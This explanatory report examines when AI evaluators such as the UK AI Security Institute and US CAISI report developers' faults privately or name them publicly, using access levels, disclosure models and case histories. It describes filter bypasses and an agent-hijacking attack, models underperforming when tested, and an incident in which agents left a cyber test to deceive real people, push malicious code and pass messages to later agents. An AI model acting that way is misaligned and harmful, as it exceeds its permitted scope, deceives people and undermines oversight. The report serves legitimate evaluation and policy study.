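# Public naming and private engagement by neutral AI evaluators and government institutes

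## Who the evaluators are, and the steps between silence and public warning

Neutral AI evaluators test AI models, or examine the companies that develop them, without favouring any company. Some are government AI institutes that advise the state, and others are independent research organisations. They try to find serious dangers before a model is released, such as its ability to help someone carry out a cyber attack or build a biological weapon. To do this, they need access to unreleased models, internal records and staff, and in Britain and the United States they depend on developers to grant it voluntarily.

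An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to test a model faces a difficulty when the results are bad. Suppose a developer has announced that the filters on its next model stop almost every request for help with biological weapons. An evaluator, testing the unreleased model with the developer's consent, gets past the filters in two days. It can tell only the developer (private engagement) and hope for a repair before release. Or it can publish the finding and identify the developer (public naming). That would correct the public claim, but the developer may not let the evaluator test its next model. There are also steps in between, and which of them makes sense depends on the evaluator's powers, the kind of problem it has found and how much the developer has let it see.

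### The evaluators and their powers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It is a taxpayer-funded research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reports a budget of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced an extra £120 million in October 2026.

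AISI has few formal powers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. It therefore cannot approve or ban a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI also has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.

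Voluntary cooperation has given AISI some access to models. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because it feared what the model could do to computer networks, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), members of Parliament warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public and company assessments differ. The case of the broken filters is one such disagreement, in which AISI may think the safeguard fails, the company may think it is good enough, and the company makes the final decision.

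The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has since been renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the federal government, working through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for pre-release tests. According to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models.

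CAISI's position is much weaker than AISI's. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. One director lasted only days in April 2026, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the center has had no permanent head since. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the government had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office.

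METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research are outside government. METR, in Berkeley, California, measures how long and difficult a task AI agents can finish unaided. Apollo, in London, looks for signs that models deceive the people who use or test them. Redwood, also in Berkeley, studies how to keep a model under control even if it is working against its operators. All three began on philanthropic grants. Grants cover salaries but don't secure access to developers' models, and private evaluators are no better placed than government ones to get it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that both Apollo and AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

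### Neutrality, independence and impartiality

People often use these words as if they meant the same thing, but an evaluator can have one of the qualities and lack another.

A neutral evaluator does not work for the success of one developer against its rivals. An impartial evaluator gives every developer the same tests, asks for the same strength of evidence and follows the same rule on publication. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an early practice of writing down the tasks, the scoring and the form of the headline claims before a model arrives, which leaves less room to go easy on a company afterwards. The precaution is worth having because several of AISI's leaders have worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

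In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) define an independent evaluation as one in which evaluators use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and communicate what they find, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. They add that the evaluator must be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep going over time. They also ask whether the evaluator can choose what to test without the provider's approval, publish without restriction, continue from one model release to the next, and run hostile tests without putting its access at risk.

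Nobody who tests unreleased models by permission can answer yes to all of that, because the developer has to agree to each test. Financial independence is easier to achieve. Adan and colleagues treat philanthropic grants as under the evaluator's control, since no provider can withdraw them at will during the funded period, and credits from a provider as only partly so. They also cite Meredith Whittaker's work on how researchers who depend on industry's infrastructure feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that might lose them access.

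A government institute can come under pressure from the government as well as from the companies it evaluates. CAISI could treat Google and xAI equally and still lose its independence if the White House decided what it may report. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials might alter or mute findings in deference to the industry.

An evaluator protects its neutrality better by applying the same publication rule to every developer than by habitually saying nothing. If one developer's claims about its filters are true and another's are false, silence about both leaves the false claims as credible as the true ones, which puts the honest company at a disadvantage.

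### What a model can do, what it did, and what the company did

Findings differ in how strongly they imply that someone is at fault. Findings about capability imply the least fault, for example that a model can find and exploit a certain class of software flaw. Most of AISI's and CAISI's routine testing measures capability. Developers run similar tests themselves, and a high score may even make the product look better.

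A finding about behaviour is an account of what a model did on a particular occasion. In 2026 Eastern Eye described an AISI test in which Anthropic's Mythos, without being told to, tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions and rewrote files to hide the evidence. Researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour. In an experiment in July, 10 of 122 AI systems targeted real websites instead of simulated ones. Such a finding embarrasses a developer more than a test score does, but the developer may have done nothing wrong. AISI was partly at fault in this case because it had given the systems unrestricted internet access, and it later acknowledged that it should not have done so without closer supervision.

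Findings about the company's conduct are the hardest to publish. An evaluator may find that the company did not run a test it claimed to have run, released a model despite knowing of a weakness, or described its safeguards as stronger than they were. The proof is usually in company records that the evaluator saw in confidence, so outsiders cannot repeat the work as they could with a test on a released model. The company also knows more about its own decisions than the evaluator does and can always reply that the evaluator has misunderstood them. The standard may be in dispute too. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the evidence to the Commons committee showed that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

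An evaluator can word the broken filters as any of these findings. "The model can give useful advice on biological weapons once a user gets past the filters" is about capability. "The filters let through our requests on Tuesday" is about behaviour. "The developer told the public something untrue" is about the company. To say that the developer knew it was untrue, the evaluator would need internal test results from before the announcement. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for weeks or months, are more likely to see such records.

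### Six steps from private to public

An evaluator with a bad finding can take any of the following steps, which run from least to most public.

1. A private report to the developer. The developer learns of the problem and decides what to do about it.
2. A private report to a government. Someone outside the company now knows, though that person may have no legal power to act.
3. Anonymous or pooled results. The evaluator publishes that, say, four models out of six failed a test, and does not identify the four.
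4. A named report that the developer has reviewed. The public learns which company is concerned, after the company has had a chance to correct errors and ask for the removal of secrets.
5. A public statement that cooperation has failed. The evaluator need not reveal its finding. It announces that the developer refused access, or left a serious concern unanswered.
6. A public warning against the developer's wishes. The evaluator publishes the finding and the name, and accepts the consequences.

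Evaluators normally report their findings privately to the developer. Eastern Eye reports that AISI passes its results to developers so that they can strengthen their safeguards before wider release. AISI's staff wrote in *Early lessons* that they wanted to be a "constructive partner" as well as an independent check on companies' claims. These two roles conflict only when a developer does not fix the problems it is told about. When *Early lessons* was written, AISI was still working out how to disclose findings to a developer when they might bear on national security.

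Reporting to a government is a bigger step for some evaluators than for others. Informing ministers is part of AISI's job, so a report to them is hardly an escalation. In late 2026 AISI officials wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports that he has since committed to pushing for major safeguards before the G20 summit of November 2027. A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had also alarmed him, so the letter's own effect can't be isolated. For METR or Apollo, going to a government means bypassing the company that gave them access.

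American agencies recommend a similar sequence in voluntary guidance for organisations that train and test AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October 2026 guidance asks these organisations to share details of incidents and near-misses with CAISI and the National Security Agency, and with the public "where appropriate".

Publishing results without naming the developers tells the public that a problem exists and spares the evaluator a dispute with any one company. But very few companies build the most capable models, so readers will guess which ones failed, sometimes wrongly, and developers that passed will also come under suspicion.

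A report that the developer has reviewed can still contain unwelcome information. Apollo doubted whether Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception were genuine, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's own report on the model for that concern. The contract determines how much a developer may change during its review.

An evaluator can say publicly that cooperation has failed. The Red Cross reserves such statements for parties that disregard its private reports. The statement keeps what the evaluator saw confidential, but the public learns that something is wrong without learning what it is. It works only if the evaluator makes such statements rarely.

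An evaluator that reports privately can still take any other step later, but it cannot withdraw a name it has made public. This is a good reason to begin privately, and it is the reasoning behind conditional confidentiality, in which the evaluator stays silent only as long as the developer cooperates and makes progress. But the release date limits how long the evaluator can wait, because users are exposed if the model goes on sale before the private exchange has led to anything.

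### What each level of access lets an evaluator conclude

An evaluator that goes public risks losing access, which Charnock and colleagues divide into access to the model, information about the model, and time. They propose three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, to interpret the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The levels are their own reading of the code, not an official standard.

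| Level | What the developer provides | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions to the model and sight of its answers and written reasoning; versions without safety training; filters on or off; outline information; at least 20 working days | Obvious weaknesses exist. Failure to find others gives only basic assurance |
| AL2 | All of AL1, plus further training of the model on the evaluator's own data, the probabilities behind its answers, the responses of its filters, and a detailed account of the developer's test methods | A more reliable estimate of the most the model can do, and of how well the safeguards stand up to a targeted attack |
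| AL3 | All of AL2, plus the model's internal workings, full internal test reports and transcripts, details of the training data, and more than 20 working days | The most accurate estimate available, including hidden abilities, and a check on whether the company reported its own results correctly |

The main weakness of AL1 is false negatives, which are dangers that the tests miss. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who collects 1,000 answers has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.905). A million users would see it often. Under AL2 the evaluator can obtain the probability that the model assigns to each successive piece of text in that answer and multiply these together to estimate how likely the answer is, without waiting for it to appear. The evaluator can also train the model further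 on suitable examples, which may bring out abilities that ordinary questions do not.

AL3 deals with the harder problem of a model that underperforms on purpose during a test. Researchers have detected some of this behavior in openly available models by inspecting their internal activity. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried such methods on a closed commercial model, but they relied on public information, and private arrangements may have gone further. They thought AL2 was clearly feasible for developers.

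In practice, evaluators have had less time than even AL1 calls for. AISI estimated in *Early lessons* that its lightest, automated round of tests took one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and that a deep assessment took several weeks. Evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is enough for little more than the lightest round.

Information matters most for findings about the company. Under AL1, the developer only makes assertions about its internal tests. For example, OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results. Such an attestation is useful, but the evaluator has to take the company's word on the point in question. Under AL3, it could check the claim against full reports and transcripts. An evaluator at AL1 could therefore show that the filters in the opening example break and compare this with the announcement,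 but it would have little evidence of what the developer knew.

An evaluator that loses its private access can test only the product that anyone can buy, and only after release. That product's filters are always on and may hide what the underlying model can do, usage limits may allow too few tests for reliable statistics, and conversations with the developer's engineers stop. The evaluator no longer needs the developer to agree to a private test, although Adan and colleagues note that researchers who test models independently have risked losing access or facing legal threats.

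## How publication affects access and a developer's willingness to fix a problem

An evaluator that could lose private access by publishing a bad finding has a reason to keep quiet. Whether it should depends on how likely the developer is to fix the fault with and without publicity, and on how much access the evaluator could lose. Two small calculations illustrate this tradeoff, one for a single finding and one for an evaluator that deals with the same developers year after year. The numbers in both are invented.

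### A single finding

Suppose the evaluator that got past the filters in two days has told the developer and must now decide whether to tell the public as well. Its decision depends on these quantities:

- L, the harm that a repair would avert
- p and q, the chances that the developer makes the repair if the evaluator stays silent (p) or publishes (q)
- W, the protection that other people gain from the warning itself, for example a company that puts off using the model
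- V, the value of future access
- a and b, the chances of keeping that access after silence (a) and after publication (b)

Silence is worth pL + aV, and publication is worth qL + W + bV. The evaluator should therefore publish if

(q − p)L + W > (a − b)V

The left side is the extra good that publication does now, and the right side is the value of the future access it puts at risk. If L is 100, p is 0.5, q is 0.7, W is 10, a is 0.95 and b is 0.6, the left side is 0.2 × 100 + 10 = 30. The evaluator should publish if future access is worth 60, because the right side is then 0.35 × 60 = 21, but should not publish if access is worth 120, which raises the right side to 42. The two sides are equal when access is worth about 86.

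An evaluator deciding whether to publish should count only what publication would change. If the developer was going to fix the problem anyway, publication adds little beyond warning others, however serious the harm. The evaluator also shouldn't attribute a loss of access to publication if the developer was about to withdraw it for another reason.

A developer's public promises can change whether an evaluator should publish. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, have committed to hosting embedded evaluators. A company that has made such a promise would embarrass itself by expelling an evaluator after a bad report. If the risk of embarrassment raised b from 0.6 to 0.8, the expected loss at V = 120 would fall from 42 to 18, and the evaluator should publish after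 all.

V is the hardest quantity to judge, and evaluators can easily set it too high. They can always argue that the next model will be more dangerous than this one, so access to it matters more. But part of the value of seeing the next model is being able to warn people about it. Suppose 50 of V's 120 comes from future public warnings. An evaluator that will never issue them, because there will always be another model to protect its access to, should value access at 70. The right side is then 24.5, and the evaluator should publish now. Evaluators can also set V too low. Rival developers may read the report and refuse the evaluator access, in which case V has to include access to their models too.

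### Why a private demand may work better

One assumption in the example is that publicity makes a repair more likely. If publicity instead makes the developer defensive, so that q is 0.4 rather than 0.7, the left side falls to zero (−10 + 10), and silence is better whenever publication puts any valuable access at risk.

*Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki, 2007) uses a bargaining game to explain how private threats can succeed in disputes between states. The conventional view is that leaders have to make threats in public to be believed, because the opponent knows that voters would punish a leader who backed down. In Kurizaki's game, the leader who receives the threat also has an audience at home. That leader looks weak after giving way to a public threat, but can give way to a private one without domestic punishment. Private threats are less believable but easier to obey, so in the game they can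 be as compelling as fully credible public ones. Kurizaki illustrates this with the dispute between the United States and Britain over the border between Alaska and Canada.

A public threat to publish can give a developer less reason to fix a problem than a private one, because complying can look like an admission of error to its investors, customers and staff. Suppose that a repair costs the developer 8 and a damaging report would cost it 20. If the evaluator threatens in private to publish, and the developer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it will, ignoring the threat costs 12 on average, so the developer gains 4 by complying. Now suppose that the evaluator makes the threat in public and the developer is sure that it will follow through. Ignoring the threat costs 20, but complying now amounts to admitting that the announcement about the filters was wrong. If that admission costs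 10 on top of the repair, complying costs 18 and the developer gains only 2, half as much as under the private threat that it doubted.

*The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min's study of diplomacy, also disputes the conventional view that private statements are easy to make and easy to dismiss.

The argument only partly applies to AI. A government that backs down quietly spares both its own people and its opponent's a war, but when a developer quietly repairs its filters, the people who relied on its announcement never learn that they were at risk, and the protection W is lost. Private pressure also does little against a false public statement, which can only be corrected in public. It therefore works better for faults in the model than for misconduct by the company. And if nobody else knows about an evaluator's threat, either the evaluator or the developer can back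 down unnoticed.

### A standing policy

When a developer decides whether to give an evaluator access, there are no findings to publish yet, so it has to base the decision on the evaluator's general policy on publication. That policy also affects how the developer will respond if the evaluator later reports a problem.

Suppose that access is worth 5 to the developer because it learns of faults early and can tell customers that outsiders have tested its model. Charnock and colleagues report, for example, that METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring when it worked inside the company in March 2026. Suppose also that each assessment has a 0.3 chance of finding a serious problem, and that publishing one costs the developer 20. Of these problems, 80 per cent cost less than 20 to fix, with an average of 8, and the rest cost more than 20. For simplicity,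 assume the developer cares only about its own costs.

An evaluator that always publishes costs the developer 0.3 × 20 = 6 on average. Access is worth only 5 to the developer, so it refuses. If the evaluator never publishes, the developer grants access but has no reason to fix anything. If the evaluator publishes only the problems that stay unfixed, the developer fixes every problem that costs less to fix than to have published. Its expected cost is then 0.3 × (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 20) = 3.12, which is less than 5, so it grants access.

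| Policy | Expected cost to the developer | Does it grant access? | Serious problems fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always publish | 6 | No | None, because the evaluator sees nothing |
| Never publish | 0 | Yes | None |
| Publish only what stays unfixed | 3.12 | Yes | 80 per cent |

The argument for conditional confidentiality is that the evaluator can offer not to publish a problem in return for a repair, which it cannot do if it always publishes or never publishes. In 100 assessments, it would find 30 serious problems, developers would repair 24 of them, and it would publish the other 6.

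The evaluator has to check the repairs itself. Otherwise, the developer could prevent publication just by promising to fix the problem. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the company either correct the problems found or give reasons for disputing them, and that the evaluator then test again, including for new faults the correction may have caused. Under this proposal, unresolved issues stay visible in the assessment record.

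The result depends on how likely the developer's models are to produce a serious finding. If the chance were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the developer's expected loss under the conditional policy would be 0.5 × 10.4 = 5.2, and it would refuse access. The developer grants access only if the chance is below about 0.48. Under a voluntary system, the companies with the most dangerous products therefore have the strongest reason to refuse, and a lenient publication policy only changes how high the chance must be before they do.

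Always publishing looks hopeless in the table because the example assumes that a repaired problem is as embarrassing as an open one. The public may be more forgiving. Suppose that the developer loses only 5 from a report of a repaired problem, and that each of the cheaper repairs costs less than 15, so that repairing is still worthwhile. Under always publishing, the developer then loses 0.3 × (0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 20) = 4.32 and grants access. The public gets a full record, and the developer still makes those repairs. Charnock and colleagues recommend something close to this for embedded evaluators, who would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and list the recommendations that the developer had not yet addressed. Companies' willingness to accept such a policy depends a good deal on whether journalists and customers give credit for repairs.

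### The temptation to protect access

Announcing that only unfixed faults will be published is a good policy, but it is hard to carry out. Once a developer has refused to repair a fault, the threat of publication has failed, and the evaluator has to decide whether to publish and risk losing access. If it values that access at 120 and considers only this one finding, it does better to stay silent.

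The developer can make the same calculation. If it thinks there is only a 25 per cent chance that the evaluator will publish, it expects to lose 5 by leaving the fault unrepaired, so it will not spend 8 on a repair. The result is then the same as if the evaluator never published, whatever policy it has announced. Mediators who threaten to blame one side face a similar problem.

An evaluator should therefore count the effect of its choice on later threats, which the calculation for a single finding leaves out. At V = 120, silence is better than publication by 12 (42 against 30). If carrying out the threat raised the chance of repairing a later fault of the same size by more than 12 percentage points, publication would be the better choice. The same gain could come from smaller improvements at several companies, since rival developers also learn that the evaluator carries out its threats.

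But an evaluator rarely gets the chance to show its resolve. Under the conditional policy, it publishes after 6 per cent of its assessments, so one that carries out ten a year would publish about once every 20 months. Developers would have very few cases to judge it by, and a single lapse would strongly affect their view of it. This is one reason for rules that bind the evaluator in advance.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that fear of a media backlash may lead developers to obscure safety information and assessors to soften their conclusions, though it does not show how often this happens.

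A softened finding is harder to detect than a withheld one. The evaluator that tested the broken filters could publish its result as an ordinary finding about capability, leaving out what the developer had announced and how little effort it took to get past the filters. It would keep its access and could justify the omissions to itself on the grounds that it had published the result.

Social ties, as well as money and access, can make evaluators gentle with developers. Kalkar and colleagues cite research by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva on the "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of leading AI companies, who move in the same professional circles and often think about AI risk in similar ways. A person may hesitate to accuse former colleagues of misleading the public even when no contract is at stake. V should include only the public value of access, but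 an evaluator's leaders may confuse this with its value to their organisation, which needs interesting work to attract staff and donors.

### The choice of a lenient evaluator

Even an evaluator that always carries out its threats needs access to the models. At present, according to Kalkar and colleagues, AI companies largely decide who tests their models, what the tests cover, who pays and what the public sees.

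In the standing-policy example, a developer gets a net benefit of 5 − 3.12 = 1.88 from an evaluator that publishes unfixed problems, and the full 5 from a lenient rival that never publishes. If customers and governments think equally well of both evaluators, the developer will choose the lenient one. The strict evaluator can compete only if its involvement is worth at least 3.12 more to the developer, for instance because a large customer insists on it. An evaluator that fears losing work to a rival may relax its policy before any developer asks.

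*Audit Cards* (2025) calls the practice "opinion shopping" and proposes that evaluation reports disclose how the developer selected the auditor, how the auditor was paid and which confidentiality terms applied. These disclosures would help readers discount a report from a hand-picked evaluator. Readers still wouldn't learn about an evaluator that the developer approached and then dropped, unless the developer had to disclose those approaches too.

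Evaluators are harder to compare when they use different methods. Adan and colleagues cite surveys of the field which found that auditors lack shared standards and tools. A developer can then defend its choice of evaluator on technical grounds, and an outsider will struggle to show that the developer chose it for its leniency.

A company can also get a flattering result from a single evaluator if it is allowed to test many versions and publicise the best. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites Singh and colleagues, who documented that Meta privately tested 27 variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, before releasing Llama 4. The paper also includes a simulation in which an evaluator gives some developers early access to its tests. The company best placed to fill the extra places on the ranking gained the advantage, whatever its attitude to safety. The paper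 set the early-access effect high enough to stand out from random variation, so the simulation shows that such an advantage can arise but not how large it is likely to be.

Government institutes are partly protected from this competition. A developer that dislikes AISI's publication policy can't hire another British government institute. But it can offer its model to CAISI alone, or to a private evaluator, and truthfully say that outsiders have tested it. Whether that satisfies people depends on how they interpret AISI's absence.

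### What people infer from silence

In theory, an audience should assume the worst when information is withheld. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analysed sellers who know how good their products are and can prove it to buyers. In Milgrom's model, buyers expect any information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product.

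Suppose an evaluator has privately scored four developers' safeguards at 90, 70, 50 and 30, and customers know the scores but not which company received which. If no company publishes its score, customers assume each has the average, 60. The company with 90 therefore does better by publishing. The average of the remaining three is then 50, so the company with 70 publishes too. That leaves an average of 40, so the company with 50 also publishes. Customers then know that the silent company has 30, even though no law required any company to disclose its score.

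Customers can infer a bad score from a company's silence only if they know a score exists, the company is free to publish it at little cost, and nobody can fake one. Private AI testing often fails to meet these conditions. A developer may have kept the whole assessment secret, or its contract with the evaluator may restrict what either can publish. Even a developer with excellent safeguards might withhold a detailed account of how to defeat its filter against biological weapons, because publishing it would be dangerous. Once customers accept that some good companies stay silent, bad ones can do the same without giving away their poor results.

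People also draw weaker conclusions than the theory predicts, even in simple settings. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which senders could choose whether to share private information with receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, at least without repeated feedback on their guesses. How much senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act. They held back more when they expected receivers to be less sceptical, and their expectations were accurate on average.

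Practice with feedback made the receivers in the experiment more sceptical, but customers of AI companies get little of it. Someone who buys a bad meal quickly learns what a missing hygiene rating may mean. AI customers see only a few major releases a year, and a weak safeguard may not cause visible harm for a long time, if ever. Professional buyers and specialist journalists may do better than the participants in the experiment, but the general public probably won't. A VoxEU article on voluntary disclosure concluded that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

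An evaluator's silence is even harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on the evaluator's policy. In the standing-policy example, an evaluator that publishes whatever stays unfixed is silent after 94 of 100 assessments. It found nothing serious in 70 of those, and the developer repaired what it found in the other 24. The evaluator therefore knows of no serious unrepaired problem in any of the 94, although its tests may have missed some. An evaluator that never publishes is silent after all 100 assessments, including 30 where it knows of such a problem. An outsider who hears nothing and thinks the two policies equally likely should put the chance of a concealed problem at about 15 per cent, whereas someone who takes silence for approval puts it at zero.

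A developer with something to hide can announce that an independent body has tested its model, and the evaluator's silence about the results will suggest that the model passed. Few readers of a product announcement will know that AISI does not certify any system as safe. One possible form of disclosure that Charnock and colleagues list is a bare statement that a review took place. This is better than complete secrecy for readers who know how to interpret it, but may be worse for those who don't.

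Kalkar and colleagues would require a public statement after every evaluation, giving its scope, overall result and limitations, which would remove much of the guesswork. The evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. A developer could then no longer avoid a bad result by withholding the necessary information, because the report would show the gap. If its contracts allow it, an evaluator can adopt part of this approach without new legislation by publishing its policy, a list of the assessments it has carried out and a short standard statement on each. Readers could then tell an assessment that found nothing from one that the developer had cut short.

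## What government institutes have published and kept private

AISI began by publishing results without saying whose models it had tested. It now publishes detailed reports on named models, and some of these reports have embarrassed the developers. It also privately helps companies fix weaknesses, and the public has learned about much of that work from the companies. CAISI works in a similar way with American developers but has criticized Chinese ones far more openly.

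### AISI's published results

AISI published its first technical results in May 2024. It had tested models that were already on the market and referred to them by colours instead of names. AISI's *Fourth progress report*, published at the same time, said that even basic "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get round a model's safety rules) worked against the models' safeguards. Because the models were not named, readers could not tell whose safeguards were weakest. The progress report also disclosed that AISI had tested one model before its release, but did not identify it.

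The colours did little to protect commercial secrets, because outsiders could have run similar tests on the same products. The colours may have protected AISI's relations with the companies when pre-release testing had barely begun.

AISI started naming models within six months. It published evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December, having tested both models with the American institute before their release. In 2026 it published separate reports on how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could carry out cyber attacks. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step simulated attacks.

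AISI still publishes some results in pooled form, as in its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, which drew on two years of tests. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the announcement by AISI's parent department, says that every system tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass and that protection varied across companies, but it doesn't name the companies that were behind. It also reports that the time testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, an increase of about 40-fold. That helps a minister who wants to know whether safeguards are getting better, but it is of little use to a hospital choosing between two products, because the hospital can't tell whether the improvement came from one developer or several.

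AISI has named models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in the titles and summaries of posts listed on its website up to late October 2026. It names no model from Google, Microsoft, Meta or xAI there, though Google DeepMind and Microsoft appear as partners. Some of the full reports cover several models and may name more. But if the pattern holds, the two American companies that have talked most about opening their systems to AISI are also the ones whose models it has criticised by name, and a company that cooperated less would have had less reason to fear such criticism.

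Most of AISI's named reports on the list are about capability, and since the summer of 2026 several have been about behaviour. In their titles and summaries, AISI does not accuse any company of breaking a promise or misdescribing its safeguards.

### Weaknesses that the companies announced

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses or testing that they had worked on privately with the two institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the most detailed example, which concerns ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Early access helped CAISI understand how the system was built, and after the release CAISI tried to break its security. It found two new security flaws, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. CAISI then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent,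 and the attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances a skilled attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

OpenAI also describes joint attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse and "rapid feedback loops" for fixing what the testers found. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company's work with the institutes began as consultations and grew into continuing tests at various stages of a model's development. AISI's brief post, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, refers readers to the companies' posts and adds that both companies had given the institute tools and details of their safeguards that were not public.

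Reporting such flaws privately first is clearly right. Announcing them before they were fixed would have shown criminals where to look, and the users at risk could have done little except stop using the product.

The difficulty is that, after the repairs, the companies chose which cases to describe. A post about successful collaboration would be unlikely to mention a weakness that the developer had decided not to fix, and neither institute published a count of the weaknesses it had reported and the developers had repaired. AISI could publish such a count for each company without revealing how any attack works. It has since continued this kind of work, and in July 2026 it posted early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of leading AI companies. The summary does not name the companies.

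### The August 2026 report

In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet during one of its cyber tests, a finding it could hardly have kept private.

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to break into. Seven models made 122 attempts in total. In 10 of those attempts, investigators found 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in the same attempt.

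In the most serious case, described earlier, a Mythos 5 agent used invented identities to try to get malicious code approved for a public software project. The project's maintainer rejected the code. The agent also tried to persuade other people to run harmful files, and one agent left messages that later agents found and used. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

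Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3 per cent). These percentages should not be read as rates of misbehaviour. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and the runs were not independent because later agents picked up what earlier ones had left behind.

AISI was frank about its own part. It had deliberately allowed internet access and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block this sort of activity, to measure the most the models could do. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a badly configured task led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going outside the test, but agents also misbehaved when they had everything they needed. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and its general security system detected unusual traffic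 only on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

In a study of similar incidents in its own testing, Anthropic said it also planned to assess the transcripts from AISI's tests. AISI said it was still investigating with both companies and intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

This was an unusual case of public naming, because AISI's alternatives were poor. The maintainer had already seen the malicious code on a public website, and AISI had to tell GitHub, which hosts the project, and the users whom the agents had contacted. If AISI had not gone public, any of them could have revealed the story, and AISI would have seemed to be hiding its own mistake. The companies also had less to lose than usual, since both had disclosed in July that their models had broken into outside systems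 during tests.

AISI had an interest in how people divided the blame. Its report discusses its own errors at length, but the iTnews headline, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, blamed only the model. The plan for an outside review was sensible because an evaluator that publishes a finding about a developer should not be the only judge of who was responsible when its own test helped cause the problem.

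### The models withheld in September

Soon afterwards AISI lost early access to some American models. The available evidence points to a decision in Washington rather than punishment by the companies for the August report.

Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was the first model that AISI did not receive, as AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee in September. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, whereas Bloomberg had reported that the company gave AISI no explanation. De Zoete also wrote in the letter that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

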